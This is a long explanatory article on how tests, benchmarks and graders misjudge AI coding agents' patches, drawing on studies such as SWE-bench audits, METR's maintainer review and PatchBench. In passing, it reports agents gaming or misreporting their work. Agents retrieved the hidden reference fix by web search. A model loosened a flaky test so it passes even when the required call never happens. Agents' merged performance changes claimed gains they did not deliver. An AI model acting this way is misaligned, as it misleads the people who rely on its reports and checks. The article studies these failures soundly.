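The researchers took the tests for the fourth check from the maintainers' fix. They tried to hide the fix from the agents, but in several runs an agent with web search found it online. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, the newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. A third of the Claude Opus 4.7 changes that stopped the crash failed those tests.

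Le and colleagues use a bug in PHP's `range()`, which builds a list of values between two endpoints, to show how a wrong fix can pass existing tests. PHP crashed on `range(9.9, [])`, whose second endpoint is an empty list, because it treated a value that was not text as text. The maintainers corrected the rule that decides how to treat mixed endpoints. A more defensive fix would raise an error whenever one of the endpoints is not text. That fix stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting '0' to a number. The maintainers' new test has four checks, and only the one that makes this call distinguishes the two fixes.

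The researchers argue that such a fix is worse than none, because it gives false assurance and can hide the remaining vulnerability. That seems too strong for the PHP example, where the defensive fix prevents the crash but breaks some legitimate calls. The argument is more convincing when other inputs can still reach the same flaw. A program that fails the maintainers' tests isn't always unsafe, since those tests may also check design choices that weren't in the bug report.

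The researchers also tested whether agents do better when the checks are easier to run. In one experiment, the prompt explained how to build and test each project, and the share of C and C++ crashes that the agent stopped rose by about 20 percentage points. The gain was much smaller in Go and Rust, where projects build more uniformly and the agent could work out the commands itself. But the researchers report that such help raised success rates without bringing the changes closer to what the developers intended, so it did little for behaviour that the checks didn't test.

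*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different set of bugs. It tested 11 agents on 213 tasks in C and C++. The best three stopped the supplied crash in more than 97% of tasks. When their changes also had to withstand other inputs that trigger the same bug, the rate fell to 75–82%. When the changes also had to give the right results on harmless inputs and pass the project's unit tests, it fell to roughly half.

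These bugs were harder than average for this purpose. Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose proper fix lies outside the functions that were running when the program crashed, so a change at the crash point was unlikely to be enough. They also treated the reference patch's output as correct, so they could have counted an acceptable fix with different output as wrong.

One bug from an earlier benchmark was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. In one kind of assignment it used the wrong limit and left them unpacked, so the part of mruby that runs the program read an ordinary value as if it were an array. The developers corrected the limit. The agent instead added a check where the crash occurred to see whether the value was an array, which left the wrong limit in the compiler.

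The agent's check stopped the supplied crash, but similar assignments elsewhere could still cause the same illegal read. If the first argument was an array, it passed the check, and mruby used the array's contents as the whole list of arguments. The program then continued with the wrong values and reported no error.

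## Requirements that tests do not state

A change can be right in every case its tests ought to cover and still be unacceptable, because software must also meet requirements that people rarely write tests for. Suppose the agent submits the repaired log function, `lines[-n:] if n > 0 else []`, together with code that loads the log. If that code reads a 10-gigabyte file into memory to return its last 20 lines, the server may run out of memory, but a test with a three-line log won't detect the problem.

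Some of these requirements could be written as tests. A developer could run the function on a large generated log and measure how much memory it uses. Others need judgment, because no test can determine whether the function belongs in this file or whether the next programmer will find it easy to change.

| Requirement | Why tests rarely cover it | Could a test check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | attackers use inputs that the developer never thought of | yes, for each attack someone can describe |
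| Speed and memory | timings vary between runs, and most test inputs are small | yes, with a large input and repeated runs |
| Compatibility | the code that relies on the old behaviour is often in other projects | yes, if someone knows what others rely on |
| Project conventions | maintainers often explain them only when they review a change | partly, since a linter can check names but not whether a design fits |
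| Ease of later change | it depends on requests that nobody has made yet | mostly not |

### Code that works and lets an attacker in

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents write code that works but is open to attack. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that had contained each one, and asked agents to write the missing code. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, asking for a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden functional tests checked whether the code worked, and hidden security tests attacked the running program.

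Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often wrote code that both worked and withstood the attacks, but it did so on only 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked on 89.1% of tasks and was also secure on 24.7%, so only about 28% of its working solutions were secure.

In one task, the model Kimi-K3 had to rewrite a Java class that imports data from an uploaded archive. The specification required the class to parse each entry as YAML. Kimi-K3 used the YAML library's default parser, which creates an object of any Java class the file names and so may let an attacker run code on the server. Kimi-K3 compiled the project, wrote its own test with 33 checks, and fixed a fault in how its code handled corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's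 safe parser and passed both sets.

The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were both functional and secure. The defence is often a check on an array's length, next to the code that uses the array. They did worst when security depended on a policy that the specification left out. Only 2.4% of attempts succeeded on tasks where an attacker could make the server fetch an address they chose, and 0.7% on tasks where the program could reveal private data. In these tasks, an agent has to work out which addresses to refuse or which data to withhold.

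Wu and colleagues then added a sentence to each task that asked for secure code. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked fell by only 1.5 points. The model could therefore have avoided many of the flaws without the reminder. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points, and every model's results on weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy remained among its worst.

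Ordinary code is probably insecure less often than this, because every task comes from a place where someone had already made a mistake, and the researchers favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. Claude Fable 5 also lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that security tests, like other tests, can miss flaws, so they give only an upper limit on how much of the code is secure.

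The same study found that agents copy flaws from the code around them. In 20 pairs of tasks from C and C++ projects, agents filled in the same missing code in two versions of a repository, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was insecure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. When later asked to review their insecure solutions, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Maintainers usually want new code to resemble existing code, so an agent that follows a project's conventions can also reproduce its vulnerabilities.

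### Speed

Speed is harder to test than a return value because it varies from run to run. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) cites an experiment on cloud servers in which a 10% slowdown was detectable only when both versions ran on the same machine in random order. A speed test also needs an input large enough for slow code to matter.

Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make a program faster or less wasteful. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark, and some of those tests were too lenient to be useful. One allowed 100 milliseconds for a function that had taken about 41 microseconds before the agent changed it. The test passed on the old code and would still pass if the function became 2,000 times slower.

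The researchers also re-ran 30 of the changes that projects had merged. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. For 28 of the changes, the accompanying tests could also run on the old code. In 17 of those cases the tests passed on the old code too, so they could not have shown that anything had improved.

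Fourteen of the 30 changes also altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. One replaced a step-by-step search with a binary search, which is faster but needs sorted data. The new search could miss a key if the program had inserted keys in descending order. The researchers chose changes they could run and that came with edited tests, so these proportions may not hold for agents' performance fixes in general.

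Ordinary bug fixes can affect speed too. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared patches that had passed the tests for the same issue, using issues from SWE-bench and a newer, similar benchmark. In 42% of 262 cases, the patches differed significantly in how many processor instructions they used, but most of the differences were tiny. The standard deviation between patches was 0.21% of the average in the median case and 133% in the most extreme one. In a case they studied closely, the slower fixes brought back a heavy dependency that the developer had deliberately removed.

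Claude Opus 5 solved the most issues of the four models but produced the fastest patch least often, so a model's test score doesn't predict how efficient its patches are. The measurements probably understate the largest differences, because Peng and colleagues used the benchmarks' own correctness tests as the workload and left out tests that read files or use a network.

### Review comments turned into tests

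Some requirements appear only when a maintainer reviews a change. A contributor to Pydantic, a Python library that validates data, wanted to leave some extra fields out of its output. The first version worked, but it changed a public data format that other programs might rely on. A reviewer suggested an optional parameter instead, and the contributor adopted it. Testing that the fields are gone is separate from testing that programs written for the old format still work.

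In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from review comments like this one. They kept only requirements that a test could check, and discarded comments that were vague or about naming or formatting. For each requirement, an AI agent looked for a place in another project where it would also make sense, planted a bug there, and wrote one test for the bug and another for the requirement. The agent also had to write two repairs, one that passed both tests and one that fixed the bug but broke the requirement. The benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 Python projects.

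In one task, a library that saves tables to a file silently accepts a data type it should reject. According to the issue, the library should raise an explicit error, and a further requirement is that the message must name the type. Raising a general error would fix the bug, but the user would have to work out which type caused it.

The agents received the requirement in writing along with the issue. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 221 of them (34.3%) failed the test for the requirement. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, failed it in 29.5% of its working repairs. Without the requirement in the prompt, this rate rose to 45.4%.

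An instruction therefore helps, but an agent may still not follow it. Including the requirement in the prompt may also make the agent less likely to fix the bug. GPT-5.4-mini fixed the bug in 61.7% of tasks with the requirement in the prompt, compared with 71.6% without it. Each model had only one attempt per task in each condition, so chance may account for some of the difference.

SWE-Gate shows that agents neglect requirements that are specific and objective, since each one has a test. It doesn't measure how often ordinary changes break such requirements, because He and colleagues kept only tasks where a natural repair could break one.

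### What maintainers reject

Someone has to read the change to check requirements that need judgment. For its March 2026 study, METR had four maintainers read 296 AI-written changes on 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one pytest. The changes came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All had passed the benchmark's tests except a few included as a check.

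The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, as they would in their own projects. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the human changes that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets a score of 50%.

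After adjustment for the human baseline, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24.2 percentage points below scores based on tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gaps for the three projects were 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the pytest figure may partly reflect that person's standards.

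The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- *Core functionality*: the change doesn't resolve the issue, or it contains bugs.
- *Damage to other code*: the change breaks something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the change is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found functional faults in more of its test-passing changes. Claude Opus 4 had far fewer test failures but more changes whose main problem was quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

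METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable changes. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also had no test or linter results, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

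The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better, but some evidence suggests that patch quality does not automatically improve with test scores. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek V3.2 with DeepSeek R1. The later models solved more tasks, but on tasks that both models in a pair solved, the later model's patches were not consistently better in static-analysis alerts, maintainability scores, processor time or memory use. These measures cover only part of what a maintainer looks for, so they could have missed an improvement.

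### Is it only taste?

Maintainers may reject a correct change as a matter of taste, since a badly formatted function can still return the right lines. In the human baseline, they rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, which gives this some support. Dividing by 0.68 corrects for their general strictness, but not for any particular dislike of how AI models write code.

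METR ran a check that should remove many small complaints, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of it came from changes that needed little more work and the rest from changes with larger problems. Those larger problems could still be about quality rather than function, and this check doesn't separate the two.

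The 24-point gap would be smaller if it counted only functional rejections. METR charts the reasons for rejection but doesn't give percentages, and the news site The Decoder reported that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, and studies with stronger tests, such as SWE-ABS, suggest that roughly 10% to 20% of test-passing changes are wrong. As a rough estimate, functional faults would therefore account for about 6 to 11 of the 24 points.

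This estimate applies error rates from other agents and projects to METR's sample. It could be too low, because a maintainer may notice faults that even the stronger tests miss, or too high, because maintainers who can't run the code may see bugs that aren't there. Still, functional faults seem likely to explain some, but not all, of the gap.

Later repairs give evidence that doesn't depend on reviewers' taste. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 agent pull requests after projects merged them. The odds that an agent pull request later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. At merge time, the changes that would need a fix looked much like the others, so reviewers had little warning. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, which could explain some of the difference.

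### Code that gets harder to change

Quality complaints can also matter because someone will have to change the code again. SWE-bench can't measure this because each task ends after one change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a program and then extend their own code several times. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python's rules into every function at the start will have to rewrite much of the program later.

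The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

```text
mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
```

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each added `if` raises it by one. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with complexity above 10. For example, a function with complexity 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200, and a function with complexity 2 and 25 lines has a mass of 10. A program with one function of the first kind and ten of the second has an erosion of 200 out of 300, or 0.67.

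The agents' programs averaged almost the same figure, 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 human-written Python repositories. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human repositories' histories. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the agents' runs. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options. The comparison with human repositories is approximate because an agent's stage adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change a single line.

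Test results don't show this decline, but most of the programs also failed at least one test. The tests were hidden, and the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages. No model completed a whole problem without a failure. The share of stages that passed the tests of basic functions fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end.

Untidy code may have contributed to that fall, but the later stages may also have been harder. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that warned agents against verbose and over-complicated code. It lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Most of the models tested started with better code under this prompt, but its quality still declined from stage to stage. Over the three to eight stages of these problems, tidier code did not make the agents'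 later changes more correct. The benchmark is too short to show whether it would after fifty changes, and it does not show whether a person would find the tidier code easier to work with.

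## When the result reflects the test or the environment and not the change

A change that meets every requirement can still fail a check. If the agent submits the repaired log function, `lines[-n:] if n > 0 else []`, and the test run fails, the code is correct, so the fault must be in the test or the environment (the machine, the installed libraries and the program that runs the tests). This is a false rejection, and an agent that blames its own change may then break working code. Environment faults can also hide real failures.

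### Tests that reject correct changes

The task for the log function was "return the last n lines of a log, n zero or more". The repaired function does this, but each of these tests would reject it:

- An *over-strict test* depends on how someone wrote a solution and not on what the solution does. It might import a helper called `tail_slice` that exists only in the reference patch.
- A test of an *unstated requirement* checks behaviour that the task never mentions, such as an error for n = −1.
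- A *contradictory test* demands something that the task rules out, such as the whole log for n = 0.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an over-strict test for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The issue was a request for pyreverse to read type hints. The reference patch did this with a new function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. A solution that puts the same logic anywhere else fails with an import error before any test runs. SWE-bench's builders had tried to remove tasks of this kind, but this one remained.

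Another task, from the algebra library SymPy, tests unstated requirements. The original pull request fixed three issues with a function called `nthroot_mod`, and its tests cover all three, but the task description contains only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which the agent had to make a security scanner list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application whose name the scanner cannot read, in a folder called `Sample.app`. Two of the agents in the study reported the folder's name, "Sample.app", instead. They failed because the test required "Sample", which is what the reference patch produces by removing the suffix. The task description did not mention removing it, and required agents to preserve names exactly, apart from trimming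 whitespace.

One test in the same benchmark contradicted its task description. The description specified a function that takes an `Element`, one part of a web page, but the test passed it a `Document`, the whole page. Code that follows the description can fail this test by using a feature that only an `Element` has.

### OpenAI's two audits

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks: 35.5% had over-strict tests, 18.8% had tests of unstated requirements, and 5.1% had other problems.

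OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. It would be 16.4% if the other 362 tasks had no such faults. METR's estimate was lower still, with the grader rejecting valid patches on 1 of 27 issues.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then also audited its 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports the results. An automatic filter used the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its repository and a researcher made the final judgment, labelling 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 (34.1%) were labelled as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

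"Broken" here covers both tests that reject correct work and tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The best model already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must have been broken tasks that it passed.

A model may pass an unfair test because it remembers the answer. The tests for one Django task in SWE-bench Verified require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it, and its reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. An over-strict test can therefore pass a model that has seen the answer while rejecting another model's sound solution.

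### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, later repaired the benchmark. AI agents looked for faults by comparing each task's text with its tests and by studying failed attempts. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the faults the agents flagged. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 in the new version, which was released in autumn 2026.

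| Main problem | Effect on grading | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated test requirement | rejects correct changes | 119 | 22 |
| Task contradicts the tests | rejects correct changes | 10 | 5 |
| Grader or environment fault | the setup can decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| Insufficient tests | accepts incomplete changes | 1 | 33 |
| Task gives away the solution | makes the task too easy | 18 | 4 |
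| Other | varies | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 repaired tasks overstates how often the old benchmark rejected correct work. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests. Repairs fixed unstated requirements or contradictions in 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, and most of those repairs added only a short detail, such as an exact value or an ordering.

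The engineers never changed a test to fit the task's text. If the text left out a behaviour that the tests checked, they added it to the text without describing how the reference patch worked. They discarded a task if the test was at fault.

To check whether a repaired task was fair, the team used blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This shows that the text contains enough information for one competent programmer to pass, but another might still read it differently and fail.

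On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). The weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Each task was solved by at least one system, so none of the remaining tests is impossible to pass. Some repairs had a clear effect. For example, no system had solved the `Sample.app` task before the text stated that the suffix should be removed, but all five systems in the comparison solved it afterward.

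These scores don't show that 99.4% of Opus 5's changes were correct in every respect, because weak tests may remain and the models may have memorized some of the public fixes. The repaired tasks are also more explicit than many real requests, where a user who wants "Sample" may not think to mention the suffix.

Faulty tests may do less harm when the aim is to compare agents. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but left the ranking of 19 agents nearly the same. A stable ranking is little help to an agent working on a single change, which needs to know whether a particular failure is real.

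### Faults in the environment

A fair test can still give a misleading result if something goes wrong when it runs. Some environment faults make the change look broken, and others make it look correct.

| Fault | What the agent or grader sees |
|---|---|
| Stale compiled file | either, since the tests run the old code |
| Missing dependency | failure, because the program or test cannot load |
| Skipped test | success in pytest, but failure in some graders |
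| No tests found | failure, unless another command hides the exit code |
| Memory exhaustion | failure, because the system kills the process |
| Parser that drops failures | possibly success, because the failures are missing from the report |

An agent can end up with stale compiled files when it checks whether a test fails without its fix. It sets its edit aside with `git stash`, runs the test, and restores the edit with `git stash pop`. During the test, Python saves a compiled copy of the old code. After that, Python will reuse the copy as long as the source file's size and modification time match the ones it recorded.

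Python may reuse a compiled file if the source file's size and modification time match the values recorded when it was compiled. A fix that only replaces `<` with `>` leaves the size the same. Python records the time in whole seconds, so the times can also match if the agent makes the fix within the same second as the file's previous change. The next run then tests the old code. The test for the bug fails although the fix is in place, and tests of existing behaviour pass even if the fix broke something. Dan and colleagues found this fault in SWE-bench Pro and changed the grader to delete compiled files before it runs the tests.

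They found most of the table's other faults there as well. One test was skipped because SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware security device, was not installed, and the grader counted the skip as a failure. pytest would have returned exit code 0 even if every test had been skipped. In other tasks, a plug-in that runs tests in parallel started up to 128 processes for a small test file and crashed with the message "no tests ran". The parser for JavaScript test results dropped failures or assigned them to the wrong file, which affected 47 tasks.

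Sometimes a correct change conflicted with the grading procedure. One task required a new configuration format, so any correct change also had to update a sample configuration file. The hidden tests included their own edit to that file, and the grader could not apply it on top of the agent's version. Across the benchmark, Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, lost 44 runs this way.

Running out of memory is harder to interpret because the change may have caused it, for example if the log function loaded a 10-gigabyte file. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When the system killed any run that exceeded the recommended resources, 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. Without a limit, 0.5% did, and the model's score was 6 percentage points higher.

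The killed runs explain only part of that gain. Tripling the memory limit cut the errors to 2.1% but did not significantly change the score, because most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. Raising it further let the agent use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large libraries. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase raised scores by only 1.54 points.

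A patch can fail because the test environment lacks a library version it needs. Builders of graders often check their environment by confirming that the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails, but this check can miss the problem. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) took 11 Go tasks whose reference patches changed the project's libraries, and built an offline store with only the library versions that each reference patch needed. Every reference patch passed, but 6 of 15 patches by AI models failed, although the benchmark had accepted all 15. All six passed once the store also held the versions they used.

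Ding and colleagues picked these tasks because they expected problems, so 6 in 15 is not a general rate. In a broader sample, they ran 59 accepted Go patches with the network switched off, and none failed. If the patches are independent, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 4.95%, by the same formula used for a long run of passes.

False success is less visible, because few people investigate a passing result. *On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) studied it in continuous integration (CI), the practice of building and testing every change automatically on a server. Across 81 projects at the telecommunications company TELUS, developers reran 11% of the jobs that reported success. They may have rerun some for other reasons, so this is only indirect evidence of hidden failures. But the paper also examined 92 public reports of jobs that reported success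 without doing all their work. The most common causes were lost or outdated output files, caching errors and ignored exit codes. In three of the reports, tests had failed but the job still reported success.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Uber. The test checks that the program calls a function named `UpdateInfo`, but the program does this in a background task and does not wait for the task to finish. The test fails if it ends before the task makes the call. This is more likely on a busy server, so the test may pass on a developer's machine and fail in CI.

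Rare flakiness adds up in a large test suite. Suppose a project has 1,000 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs. If the tests are independent, they all pass with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. So about 63% of full test runs on a correct change will have at least one failure.

This makes a failed run much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a change was correct with probability 0.60, and a failure lowered this to 0.11. If the same suite also failed by chance 63% of the time, a failure would lower the probability only to 0.53. A pass would still raise it to 0.78, because the chance failures affect correct and incorrect changes equally. An agent can recover much of the lost information by checking which test failed and whether that test is related to the change.

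The cause of a flaky failure is often hard to find by reading code and logs. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests of whole web applications, and the test code and CI log were enough to identify a cause for only 36. The most common identified cause was an unstable network or external service, and the test code doesn't show whether a website was down.

Agents may also add to the problem by writing flaky tests. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a static analysis flagged agent-written tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones, mainly because they used random values or files carelessly. The analysis did not run the tests, so it could not confirm that they were flaky.

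Removing flakiness can stop a test from detecting real failures. When Li and colleagues gave a model only the code of the Uber test, it changed the test to allow `UpdateInfo` to run at most once. This stopped the random failures, but the test would then pass even if `UpdateInfo` never ran. The proper fix makes the test wait for the background task.

### What repeated runs can settle

If a test fails and then passes on identical code, something other than the code's text must have affected the result. The change may still have caused the failure. If an agent adds a background task and forgets to wait for it, the test can fail on one run and pass on the next because of a real bug in the change.

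Rerunning tests until they pass is risky. Suppose a change has a timing fault that makes a test fail 80% of the time. The probability that the test passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a system which keeps only the final pass selects changes that passed by chance, and recommends recording every attempt.

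A repeated failure doesn't rule out flakiness either. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) covers 52,610 builds that developers of Java projects reran without changing the code. In 67.73% of them, at least one job passed in one run and failed in another. More than a quarter of these flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the result changed, and some needed 20. The developers probably reran builds they already suspected, so the share of all failures that are flaky is likely much lower. In *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023), a study of the cloud software project OpenStack, 42% of failed builds passed when rerun.

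Rerunning a test cannot expose a fault that affects every run. Ding and colleagues repeated 1,929 recorded evaluations of a coding agent that modifies itself. Only two gave mixed results over three normal runs, which suggests that the tests were stable. But 23 evaluations disagreed with the original record in all three normal runs and in three more runs with less computing power. In nine of these evaluations, the tests needed a web address that the isolated test machine could not reach. Seven others matched the record when the researchers used a different machine.

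A failure can also be stable and real but come from someone else's change. In *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026) inspected a random sample of 383 failed builds from seven Apache projects. Developers had marked 45 of them (12%) as unrelated to the change under test. The researchers also collected a larger set of such failures with a keyword search. In that set, developers typically took several hours to post that the failure was unrelated, though they were presumably doing other work for some of that time.

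### Telling a bad test from a bad change

An agent should first confirm that the right tests ran on the right code. The output should list the expected number of tests, with none skipped. If the agent suspects that the tests are running an old copy, it can temporarily add an error to the function it changed. If a test that calls the function still passes, it is not running the new code.

The results also have to be recent. Dan and colleagues found that runs by three open-weight models had roughly twice the odds of solving the task if the agent ran tests after its last edit. Testing may not have caused all of the difference, since an agent whose work is going badly may run out of time before a final test.

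Agents seem to be poor at noticing when a result is out of date. *SWE-Shift* (2026) changes the workspace while an agent is working. None of the 17 systems it tested succeeded on tasks where earlier evidence no longer applied and the agent had to gather new evidence before finishing. But when every system scores zero, the benchmark's own tests may be faulty.

The agent can run the failing test on the code from before its change. A separate copy of the repository is safer for this than `git stash`, which can leave stale compiled files behind. If an existing test fails on both versions with the same error, the change probably did not cause the failure. If the test consistently passes on the old code and fails on the new code over several runs of each, the change is the likely cause.

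A test that fails only on the new code can still be wrong about what the code should do, so the agent has to compare the failed assertion with the task. For the repaired log function, a test that expects the whole log at n = 0 conflicts with "the last n lines". It is less clear whether a test that expects an error at n = −1 is wrong, because other functions in the project may raise an error for negative numbers. In that case, the test reflects a convention that the agent could have found.

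When reading does not settle the matter, another agent could write the function from the task alone, much as the engineers did in blind re-implementation. If both solutions meet the task as written and fail the same assertion, the test is suspect. Dan and colleagues used a version of this method. They had four agent setups attempt every task, which flagged 39 tasks that the comparison of texts and tests had missed. But two models can misread a task in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove that the test is wrong.

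Jarmak recommends a third status, "indeterminate", for a check that can't be shown to have run on the intended version of the code. The agent should repeat such a check rather than reject the change. If the check did run and the test contradicts the task, another run won't help. The agent should tell the user about the conflict and change neither the test nor the correct code, because only the user knows which of the two matches what they intended.

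## What error messages say about the cause of a fault

A check that fails because the code is wrong has detected a fault, but the agent still has to find it. The check's output locates the fault if it points to the code that has to change, and explains the fault if it shows why that code is wrong. Many error messages show only that a fault exists.

Suppose the log project gains a test that asks for zero lines and expects an empty list. With the faulty `lines[-n:]`, pytest prints something like this:

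```text
>   assert last_lines(["a", "b", "c"], 0) == []
E   AssertionError: assert ['a', 'b', 'c'] == []
tests/test_log.py:9: AssertionError
```

The test detects the fault, but the line number it reports is in the test file, where nothing is wrong. The agent can quickly find the faulty line by following the call to `last_lines`, which has only one line of code, but it still has to work out that minus zero is zero. Finding that line would take longer if the test called a report generator that reached `last_lines` through five other functions.

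Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) sort feedback in a similar way in *ConvCodeWorld*. They say that compiler messages locate only syntax and type errors, that test results locate faults as far as the tests cover the code, and that neither offers guidance on the repair. This slightly overstates how well tests locate faults, because a program may fail somewhere other than where the fault is.

### Why a type error can appear far from the mistake

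A type checker finds a conflict between pieces of code, and it usually can't tell which piece is wrong. Here someone has put quotation marks around a number:

```python
count = "20"
size = count
recent = last_lines(log, size)
```

A Python type checker reports an error on the third line, where the call passes `size`, which is text, to a parameter declared as `n: int`. The mistake is in the first line. Converting `size` to a number in the call would clear the error but leave `count` as text for any other code that uses it.

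In languages such as OCaml, the compiler can work out the types without annotations by a method called unification. It gives each name an unknown type, collects equations between the types, and solves them one at a time. Let a be the type of `count` and b the type of `size`. In such a language, the three lines would give these equations:

1. a = text, because of the quotation marks.
2. b = a, so b = text.
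3. b = number, because the function negates its second argument.

The third equation contradicts the other two, so the compiler reports the third line. If it had worked in reverse, it would have inferred that b and a were numbers and reported the first line. Nothing in the equations shows which one the programmer got wrong, so the reported location depends on the order in which the compiler works. When the chain of equations runs through several functions, that location can be far from the mistake.

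One mistake can also cause many errors. If an agent misspells `last_lines` when defining the function, the checker reports an unknown name at every call, perhaps forty times, and nothing at the definition. Similarly, in the gcc study, programs written in Python produced a series of C syntax errors.

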